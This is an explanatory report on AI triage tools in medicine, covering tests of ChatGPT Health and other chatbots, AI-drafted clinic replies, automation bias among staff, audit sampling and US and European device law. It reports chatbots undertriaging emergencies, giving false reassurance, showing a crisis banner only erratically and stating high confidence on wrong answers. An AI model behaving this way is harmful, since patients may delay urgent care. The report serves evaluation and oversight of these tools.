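The figure also includes opinions that raised false alarms, according to the paper's methods, as well as friends playing symptoms down. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent, and almost all of the shifts that followed an opinion stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. In the clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health undertriaged slightly less often when the prompt included somebody's opinion, though the difference could be due to chance. The test therefore shows that an irrelevant remark can change the answer in a borderline case, but it gives only weak evidence that a relative's reassurance leads the chatbot to give false reassurance.

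Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect. But the test can't rule out a disparity as serious as an undertriage rate 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

### A missing crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient gave only symptoms, but in none when the prompt also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. A patient who is not shown the banner is tacitly reassured and would not know that anything was missing.

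There is weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that the banner was inverted, meaning that it appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 when the patient did not. All 23 came from a single scenario. The data do clearly show that the banner was unpredictable. That alone is a concern, because according to Medical Economics, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

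### One letter or a full answer

The referees accepted the value of a quick independent test but questioned how well it matched real use. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) includes their objections that ordinary people don't write like the clinicians who wrote the vignettes, that making the chatbot answer with a letter hides any hedging, and that someone in a real emergency is more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. One referee pointed out that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, since most of the variations barely changed the output.

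Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy vignettes are a best case and that a chatbot would probably do no better with a patient's incomplete account. This is plausible but not certain, because in a real conversation the chatbot can ask for missing details.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format directly. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer or larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each vignette used either the original wording or a version that sounded like a patient, and the models were asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters. The table shows undertriage on the four vignettes that make up the two original emergencies.

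| Wording | Letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | 21% | 50% |

The written answers were safer than their scores suggest, because the scale has no letter for "today". Every answer scored as too low had been placed in the 24–48 hour category, but the model had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or she couldn't check.

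An earlier experiment with a different asthma case found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers. Anyone quoting a chatbot's undertriage rate should therefore state the format used to measure it.

The re-analysis doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the team couldn't test because it was unavailable in their region. Given the original prompt for the asthma case with test results, the six other models chose the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, chose a lower level of urgency for that prompt and for most of its variants. The letter format alone can't explain this, because the other models answered correctly in the same format.

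The asthma case without test results is harder to judge. Three doctors working from published guidelines had agreed that it was an emergency, but a doctor on Fraile Navarro's team disagreed that it had to be one, and the other models also assigned a lower level in most attempts. If the three doctors were wrong, 15 of the 33 undertriaged responses were not errors.

Conditional advice also carries a risk, because it leaves the final triage decision to the patient. By a keyword count, 60% of the written answers made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have, such as a temperature or whether a symptom came back. That is reasonable if the patient can check and does. But our patient might read sound advice to call an ambulance if she becomes short of breath, decide that she is only a little breathless, and wait.

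The chatbot's confidence won't help her decide. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a later test of newer models, 95.6% of confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots undertriaged. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones.

OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, rather than for a single recommendation from a single prompt. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI also states that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer does little to answer the criticism, since a chatbot can tell someone to wait two days without diagnosing or treating anything. Whether such a disclaimer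 keeps a product outside medical device law is a separate question.

CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI rolled out Health in ChatGPT in July 2026, so the January figures may not describe the product people use now.

### People and chatbots together

OpenAI's point about conversations is fair, and a randomised trial from the University of Oxford is relevant to it. Lin summarises the trial, by Bean and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally choose, typically a search engine. The researchers themselves also entered the full scenarios into the chatbots.

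| | Identified the condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People talking to a chatbot | 34% | 44% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those who used their usual source.

Conversation made the results worse in this trial. Participants often left out details that the chatbot needed, and small changes in emphasis or wording could lead to very different advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who cite the trial, note that people also misapplied correct guidance from the chatbot.

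Our patient could make both mistakes. She might write that her chest feels tight after a stressful week but not mention her long flight on Sunday, because she sees no connection. If the chatbot then lists anxiety, muscle strain and a clot as possibilities, she may settle on anxiety because she already suspected it.

Even with all the information, the chatbots chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, although they almost always identified the condition (first row of the table). The ketoacidosis responses had the same gap between identifying the condition and choosing the right action, and a developer who tests only diagnosis will miss it.

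Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. A person who is ill can answer a question about how the pain feels, but may also be frightened, in a hurry or keen to hear that nothing is wrong. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by testing its current product the same way and publishing the results.

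### Drafts written for a doctor to send

A patient can also receive false reassurance from her own clinic. Some message systems now use a language model to draft a reply from the patient's message and parts of her record. A doctor or nurse reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. A chatbot's answer gets no such check, but staff can still miss errors in a draft that reads well.

A draft can understate urgency even if every statement in it is true. When the woman asks for more tablets, the draft might confirm the refill, thank her for mentioning her tight chest and suggest discussing it at her next appointment. Because the reply arrives under her doctor's name, she has more reason to trust it than she would a chatbot.

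The best-known harm figures come from *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024). GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 simulated questions from cancer patients, and six radiation oncologists assessed them. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologist judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was.

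The patients were invented and nobody sent the drafts, so the 7% figure is not a rate of actual harm. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The type of error still matters, because the written answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected from 2026 models sometimes conveyed less urgency than the letters the same models chose for the same message, and a drafted reply is also a written answer. However, those models were addressing patients directly and had no doctor's record to work from, so a clinic can't assume its drafts would have the same error rates.

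A conditional answer is also riskier in a drafted reply than in a chat. A chatbot that asks about breathlessness can respond to the patient's answer within seconds, but if a clinic's message asks at five in the afternoon, nobody may read the answer until the next morning. A clinic that uses drafts should therefore have staff telephone patients with possible emergencies rather than send a better-worded message.

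### Compared with no advice or a web search

Chatbots can give people advice when clinics are closed. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), about 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. At three in the morning, the alternatives may be a search engine, a long wait on an advice line or no advice at all.

Some people seek care because of a chatbot. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with making them act. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, but the story is consistent with the test results, in which ChatGPT Health sent every stroke patient to the emergency department.

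Whether a chatbot does more good than harm depends on what people would have done without it. In this invented example, 20 people have an emergency. Fourteen would have sought care anyway and six would have stayed at home. The chatbot sends 85% of each group to hospital, and everyone follows its advice.

| | Chatbot advises going | Chatbot advises waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Would have gone anyway (14) | 12 | 2 |
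| Would have stayed at home (6) | 5 | 1 |

Seventeen people now get care instead of 14, so the chatbot helps overall. Five people gained, but two who would have gone to hospital stayed at home because of it. If the chatbot recognised only half of the emergencies, about 10 people would get care, and patients as a group would do better without it. If everyone follows its advice, the chatbot helps overall only when it recognises a larger share of emergencies than patients would have acted on by themselves.

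The real balance could be less favourable than the example suggests. If a chatbot recognises dramatic emergencies but misses gradual ones, its advice may match what people already planned to do, whether that was calling an ambulance or dismissing their symptoms. But not everyone follows the advice, and a worried patient may go to hospital regardless.

The Oxford trial is the best available comparison of chatbots with web search, and it found no advantage for chatbots in choosing what to do. Every group in the trial had some source of advice, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than no advice.

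Fewer needless visits would also benefit patients and crowded clinics, but the ChatGPT Health test gives little reason to expect them. Although the chatbot kept non-urgent patients out of the emergency department, it sent nearly two-thirds of them to a doctor they did not need. It told a patient with a mild sore throat and no test results to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. Whether this advice adds visits depends on how many of these patients would have booked one anyway.

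A chatbot could pass uncertain cases to a nurse, as NHS 111 did with the eye emergency. The patient would be in a queue where somebody could correct a mistake, and the service would keep much of its advantage at night. But the chatbot would also send the nurses patients with sore throats, and the woman with chest tightness would have to wait behind those patients.

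## How far staff follow a label, and what their review misses

Nurses who check the software's labels can correct its mistakes, but they can also ignore correct labels or accept wrong ones. Patient outcomes therefore depend on how nurses respond as well as on the software.

A label's influence is the share of patients whose time, place or type of care would have been different without it. This includes patients whose care the label delays. If a flag moves one scan to the front and five other patients wait longer as a result, it has influenced six people's care.

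A tool's influence on staff is separate from its accuracy. Suppose nurses decide whether each of 1,000 patients is urgent, and on their own they get 800 right. Tool A gets 950 right and disagrees with the nurses about 200 patients. Tool B gets 650 right and disagrees about 250.

| | Nurses switch to the tool's label | Patients relabelled | Final labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Never | 0 | 800 |
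| Tool A | In half of disagreements | 100 | 875 |
| Tool B | Always | 250 | 650 |

The accurate tool has no effect if nurses ignore it, but if they always follow the poor one, a quarter of the patients get a different label and 150 fewer are labelled correctly.

A new label also has to change what happens next. At a quiet hour, a patient who moves from level 3 to level 2 may see a doctor no sooner. Leaving aside the knock-on delays for other patients:

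**Influence = share of patients about whom the tool and staff disagree × share of those for whom staff switch × share of switches that change care**

If tool A's label differs from the nurse's for 20% of patients, nurses switch to the tool's label in half of those cases, and 60% of the switches change care, then the tool changes care for 6% of patients (20% × 50% × 60%).

### Measuring influence

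Nobody can see how the same patient would have fared without the label, so researchers compare groups. One way is to run the software silently at first, recording each hidden label and what staff did, and then make the labels visible. If patients with a hidden "urgent" label waited 40 minutes on average and those with a visible one wait 25, the label may have cut the wait by 15 minutes, unless staffing or the season also changed. Hospitals seldom collect the data for this comparison. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that only three groups had run silent trials. Most groups had not measured the software's performance in the same way before and after launch.

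In a stronger design, the software scores every case but staff see the result only in a random selection, so the shown and hidden cases should differ only by chance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026) used this design at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres. They studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. A model scored each patient's risk from the call record, and in a random half of situations the dispatcher saw which patient had the highest score.

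| The first ambulance went to | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| The patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| The sickest patient, judged by vital signs on arrival | 62.5% | 68.3% |

The display changed who got the first ambulance in at least 27 of every 100 situations, and each change affected how long at least two patients waited. But dispatchers chose the sickest patient in only about 6 more situations per 100. The other changes either did not affect accuracy or cancelled one another out.

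The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that filling the gaps with different random numbers can make the gain statistically non-significant. The change in dispatchers' choices, by contrast, is far too large to be due to chance.

A third design compares patients just above and just below a cut-off. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied a program at Stanford Hospital that scored ward patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of suddenly getting worse. When a patient's score reached 65, the program alerted their nurse and doctor, who were told to meet and go through a checklist. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. A jump in outcomes at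 65 is therefore probably due to the alert.

At the cut-off, the alert lowered the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The researchers ran the same analysis on scores that the hospital had calculated without alerting staff, and found no significant jump at the cut-off. This is a good check, because a jump would have pointed to a cause other than the alert.

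The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it applies only to patients near the cut-off. It measures the combined effect of the alert and the meeting. Staff decide on emergency calls and transfers, and deaths in hospital hardly differed, so the result is better evidence that the alert changed care than that it saved lives.

### The Danish cardiac arrest trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and then explain how to give chest compressions. In Copenhagen, a program analysed live emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the program's alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests.

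The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the probability passed a cut-off, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or recorded it without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588 of them. They excluded most because the national register showed no cardiac arrest, and others for reasons such as someone having started compressions before calling. The remaining 654 were confirmed arrests, all of which the program had detected.

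| | Alert shown (318) | Alert hidden (336) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and about 22 seconds after one would have appeared in calls where alerts were hidden. The alerts seem to have had almost no influence on dispatchers.

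The program detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed despite an alert on the screen, and the others about 20 seconds sooner.

Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 82% of those assigned to be shown were false. Acting on every alert in both groups would have led to 1,519 more full emergency responses and 54 more recognised arrests, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. That may be justified for a cardiac arrest, but a dispatcher sees the false alarms one at a time and learns to discount them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the program gave no explanation for its alerts. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have trained dispatchers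 more.

The trial also had little chance of showing a benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a 10-point improvement in recognition, but dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so recognition could not have risen that much even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The results are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in recognition to a 7-point rise. They rule out a large effect, but a small one could still matter in cardiac arrest.

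Because the trial covered only arrests that the program detected, it could not test what happened when the program missed one. Dispatchers who are used to alerts might take the lack of one as a sign that the heart is still beating.

Few trials have followed. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, includes five studies of software that supports dispatch decisions, one of which was a randomised trial.

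### What an override rate measures

Hospitals can easily count how often staff override a label. Swedish dispatchers sent the ambulance to someone other than the highest-scored patient in 19% of the situations where they saw the score. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a study of hospital wards, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 patients with an alert within 24 hours.

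On their own, these rates are a poor measure of influence. Swedish dispatchers followed the score 81% of the time, but they chose the same patient 54% of the time without seeing it, so only the 27-point difference reflects the score's influence. Similarly, staff would have reassessed some of the ward patients without an alert.

In the ward study, cardiac arrests were also less common among patients whose alert led to action (1.06%) than among those whose alert did not (2.07%). But staff chose whom to reassess, so the two groups may have differed from the start in ways that statistical adjustment missed.

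A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it. To tell these apart, a hospital needs to know whether staff override wrong labels more often than right ones. In Sweden, dispatchers' overrides made decisions slightly worse. Dispatchers chose the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, but would have done so 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the score.

The display also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model's top-ranked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, so dispatchers should have overridden it more often when confidence was low. They overrode it 18% of the time when confidence was high and 20% when it was low. Dispatchers and nurses do not seem to have made much use of the confidence mark, though they may have known things about the patients that vital signs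 do not capture.

The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 when the score was visible. Quicker decisions help the patient who gets the ambulance, but they may also mean that dispatchers and nurses discussed the choice less, which the trial did not measure.

### When staff accept a wrong label

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Most experiments on it involve diagnosis or treatment, so they are only indirect evidence about triage.

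*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
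|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The experiment does not show how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the last 40 wrong.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave their own answer before they saw any AI feedback. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on tissue samples, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases, although AI improved participants' performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation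 bias more frequent, though there were too few cases to rule out an effect. It did seem to make the consequences worse, which matters in a crowded emergency department.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a common remedy, hiding the software's output when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and the clinicians chose the treatments. For conditions the software was likely to get wrong, some clinicians saw its prediction and others saw a message that it deferred to them.

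| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Software deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Before starting, clinicians in the deferral group had to acknowledge that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Many still seem to have taken a hidden prediction as reassurance, or to have focused on the conditions for which the software did show one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to confirm this difference.

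Not all clinicians follow AI advice so readily. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the notes of specialists who had received their chatbot's reports and those of specialists who had not. This eases the concern that specialists copy the reports, but it also means that the reports had little visible influence on those decisions.

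### Reviewing drafted replies

Checking a drafted reply is harder than accepting or rejecting a label, because the doctor also has to notice what the draft leaves out, such as a question about breathlessness. In a 2025 simulation, primary care doctors missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the draft replies and edited nearly all of those they used. But an edit does not prove that the clinician checked the message's urgency, since she may have only shortened the reply and changed the greeting.

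Checking also takes up the time that drafts are meant to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might cancel out this gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Clinics that adopt drafts to save time therefore have an incentive to check them less.

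### The cases nobody checks

As with misrouted messages, staff mostly check the cases that software marks as urgent, and they check those marked low priority late or not at all. This also skews the override log towards corrections of urgent labels.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,100 messages a day, of which 20 are urgent. A router sends 100 to the duty nurse, including 15 of the urgent ones, and marks the other 1,000 as low priority. The nurse reads those 100 and downgrades 85, so the override log contains 85 corrections for too much urgency and none for too little. The router's sensitivity appears to be 100% because it caught every urgent message among those she checked, but its real sensitivity is 75% because it missed 5 of the 20.

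If a manager takes the log as a sign that the router is too cautious and raises the cut-off, the measured sensitivity will stay at 100% even as the router misses more urgent messages.

A late review may not be enough either. A staff member who opens our patient's message at four in the afternoon knows that the router marked it low priority. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians undertreated patients when the software gave no prediction, and an explicit low-priority label could well influence staff more.

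### What 300 clean messages prove

The clinic can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of low-priority messages. Suppose a nurse reads 300 and finds nothing urgent. If 1% of low-priority messages were really urgent, the probability of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, the clinic can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. If the clinic gets 1,000 low-priority messages a day, a rate of 1% means 10 missed patients every day.

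If the router in the example above missed 10 urgent messages and caught 15, it would have missed 40% of all urgent messages, and an audit that found no missed messages could not rule this out. With the actual five missed messages a day, the audit would still find none of them about 22% of the time.

A quick rule is to divide 3 by the number of messages read. The table assumes that a nurse takes two minutes per message and finds no misses.

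| Messages read | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed per day, among 1,000 | Nurse's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 100 hours |

One urgent message among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, or 16 a day.

A sample of 300 is still useful for detecting a bad tool. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found undertriage rates that ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined undertriage differently. If 2% of the messages labelled low-priority were urgent, the chance of finding no urgent messages in a sample of 300 would be about 1 in 400.

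The auditor should not know which label each message received. If she knows that all 300 were labelled low priority, automation bias can affect the audit too. Mixing in flagged messages reduces this risk, though she then has more to read.

### Which reviews help, and what they cost

Asking staff to decide before they see the label is one of the more promising designs. It may explain why wrong feedback did much less damage in the radiography experiment than in the mammography one, although the tasks and participants also differed. At a triage desk, this design could add little work, since the nurse has to assess the patient anyway. But in a message inbox it removes most of the benefit of labelling, because somebody has to read every message before seeing its label.

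Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer to software more when its output is hard to check, according to the review. This suggests showing nurses the facts behind a label, such as the old clot in our patient's record, in a form they can verify quickly. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* had fewer concerns about a summary of the patient's information than about a recommendation, although some feared the summary could be incomplete or misleading.

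None of these designs helps patients whose messages nobody opens. To help those patients, the clinic has to spend time on the low-priority messages. The table compares four ways to do this with the same 1,000 messages, five of which are urgent. It assumes that a full reading takes two minutes, that a skim takes 15 seconds, and that three of the five urgent messages scored just below the cut-off.

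| Daily review | Staff time | Urgent messages that staff would open |
|---|---|---|
| Read every message in full | 33 hours | 5 |
| Skim every message | 4 hours | 5, though a skim may overlook some |
| Read the 100 messages just below the cut-off | 3.3 hours | 3 |
| Read 30 messages at random | 1 hour | About 1 a week |

If staff read every message, they lose most of the benefit of having a router. If they read only the messages nearest the cut-off, they find far more urgent ones per hour than they would by random sampling, but they cannot measure the overall miss rate, and they overlook messages that the router misclassified with high confidence. Our patient's request for tablets could be one of these. A random sample can reveal such errors, and reading 30 messages a day gives a sample of 300 in ten days.

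A clinic could reasonably do both, which would take a little over four hours of a nurse's time a day. The nurse must read the messages near the cut-off within an hour or so of their arrival, because finding the chest tightness the next morning counts as a caught error but doesn't help the patient.

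## When medical device law covers triage software

Under both American and European law, triage software can be a medical device even if it doesn't name a disease. The classification depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, and sorting patients by urgency can be enough. In the United States, it can also depend on whether a nurse has time to check the urgency label the software assigns. If the software is not a medical device, a company can sell it without regulatory review.

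### Informing, driving and diagnosing

Official guidance in the US and Europe refers to a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) ranks software by how much its information matters to a care decision and how serious the patient's situation is.

Software informs care if its output, such as a summary of treatment options, will not trigger action immediately or soon. It drives care if its output guides the next test or treatment, and the framework explicitly places triage at this level. Software at the top level diagnoses or treats, and somebody will act on its output immediately or soon.

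A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. In a serious situation, delay can still cause lasting harm, but the user normally has time to notice a wrong recommendation. The two scales combine into four categories, and category IV has the greatest impact on patients.

| Patient's situation | Diagnoses or treats | Drives care | Informs care |
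|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A program that flags scans for a possible clot in the lung belongs in category III because it drives care in a critical situation. An app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and wakes the sleeper, one of the framework's examples, is also in category III.

Two further rules raise the category of some triage tools. If a manufacturer intends its software for several situations, the most serious one determines the category, so software that routes a clinic's whole inbox is categorized by the messages about chest pain rather than the refill requests. If laypeople use software in a serious situation without professional support, the situation counts as critical. A chatbot that advises a woman alone at home would be in category III even if its maker claimed that it handled only serious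 conditions, not critical ones.

Reassurance is hard to classify under the scheme. A program that advises a patient to stay at home is still doing triage, because it sorts patients by urgency and might have answered the same question by advising her to call an ambulance. But a company could argue that the program only informs, since advice to stay at home triggers no immediate action.

The framework is not law, and it ranks software by its intended use rather than its measured effects. IMDRF recognises that safety also depends on how heavily people rely on an output and whether they can spot an error, but neither affects the category. Two programs that recommend acuity levels for the same purpose get the same category, even if nurses always follow one and ignore the other. A follow-up IMDRF document (2025) gives examples of how to link a program's features to its risks.

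### The four criteria in American law

In 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
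2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it when making a decision about a patient.

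FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Under Criterion 1, one set of vital signs from a clinic visit is generally not a pattern, so software that recommends an acuity level using the triage nurse's readings can meet the criterion. Hourly oxygen and heart rate readings are a pattern, so software that uses them to warn of a ward patient's decline is a device.

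Criterion 3 requires that the software's recommendations go to a health care professional. FDA counts anyone whom a state or other authority has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including nurses and pharmacists. A receptionist would not normally qualify, so a router that sends its urgency labels only to a receptionist could not normally use the exemption. The router would need the exemption only if it had a medical purpose.

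Criterion 4 depends partly on what the developer discloses. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the algorithm, the data behind it, the validation results and any inputs missing for the patient in question. One example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the program is still a device because doctors can't see which variables influenced its suggestions.

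### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. FDA used to require a list of options, and critics complained that this forced developers to invent alternatives when guidelines pointed to one best option, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

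In FDA's view, software that gives a single specific output still fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, but its developer does not have to seek clearance.

In one example from the guidance, FDA will not enforce medical device requirements for software that routes a patient with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. The same kind of software remains under FDA oversight if the patient has acute back pain after an injury and may need immediate care. The guidance similarly distinguishes predicting a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from predicting the risk in the next 24 hours.

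Law firms interpret FDA's revised guidance on such time-critical software differently. In the 2022 version, time-critical use was a reason to fail Criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says FDA moved this limit to Criterion 4 and kept its overall approach. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says FDA spreads the analysis across both criteria. An article in the National Law Review notes that a reference to time-critical use remains under Criterion 3, possibly by oversight. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the update as a move towards a more hands-off approach.

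According to the corrected version's revision history, FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making from two pages to match the 6 January update. The explanation of Criterion 3 no longer lists time pressure as a reason to fail, but the explanation of Criterion 4 does, because a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington was therefore right about where the limit now applies, and the leftover wording seems to have been a mistake.

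Several of the examples still support Cooley's reading, describing software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. The simplest interpretation is that the specific output fails Criterion 3 and the time pressure fails Criterion 4. Which criterion covers time pressure hardly matters to a developer, because software has to meet all four, and the new enforcement discretion doesn't cover time-critical software either. McDermott's description is fair for decisions that aren't urgent, but not for emergency triage.

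Some of these examples involve no new diagnosis. One is a program that uses a radiologist's written findings and other information from a stroke patient's admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. FDA treats it as a device even though it doesn't analyse images.

An acuity recommender in an emergency department is probably a device for the same reason. The guidance includes no example of one, and Covington notes that FDA has still not explained when a decision is time-critical. Moving a patient from level 5 to level 4 may not be time-critical. But a recommender also has to identify patients for levels 1 and 2, and its developer would struggle to argue that a triage nurse has time to study a validation report while those patients wait.

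### A device class for imaging flags

Software that analyses a scan fails Criterion 1, so an imaging worklist flag is a device no matter how much time the radiologist has. US law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, the strictest of three classes, until FDA decides otherwise. In September 2017, Viz.ai asked FDA to classify its product ContaCT, and in February 2018 the agency put it in class II.

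FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added this type of software to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. The online version of the regulations, the eCFR, still listed it in July 2026. Later products can reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

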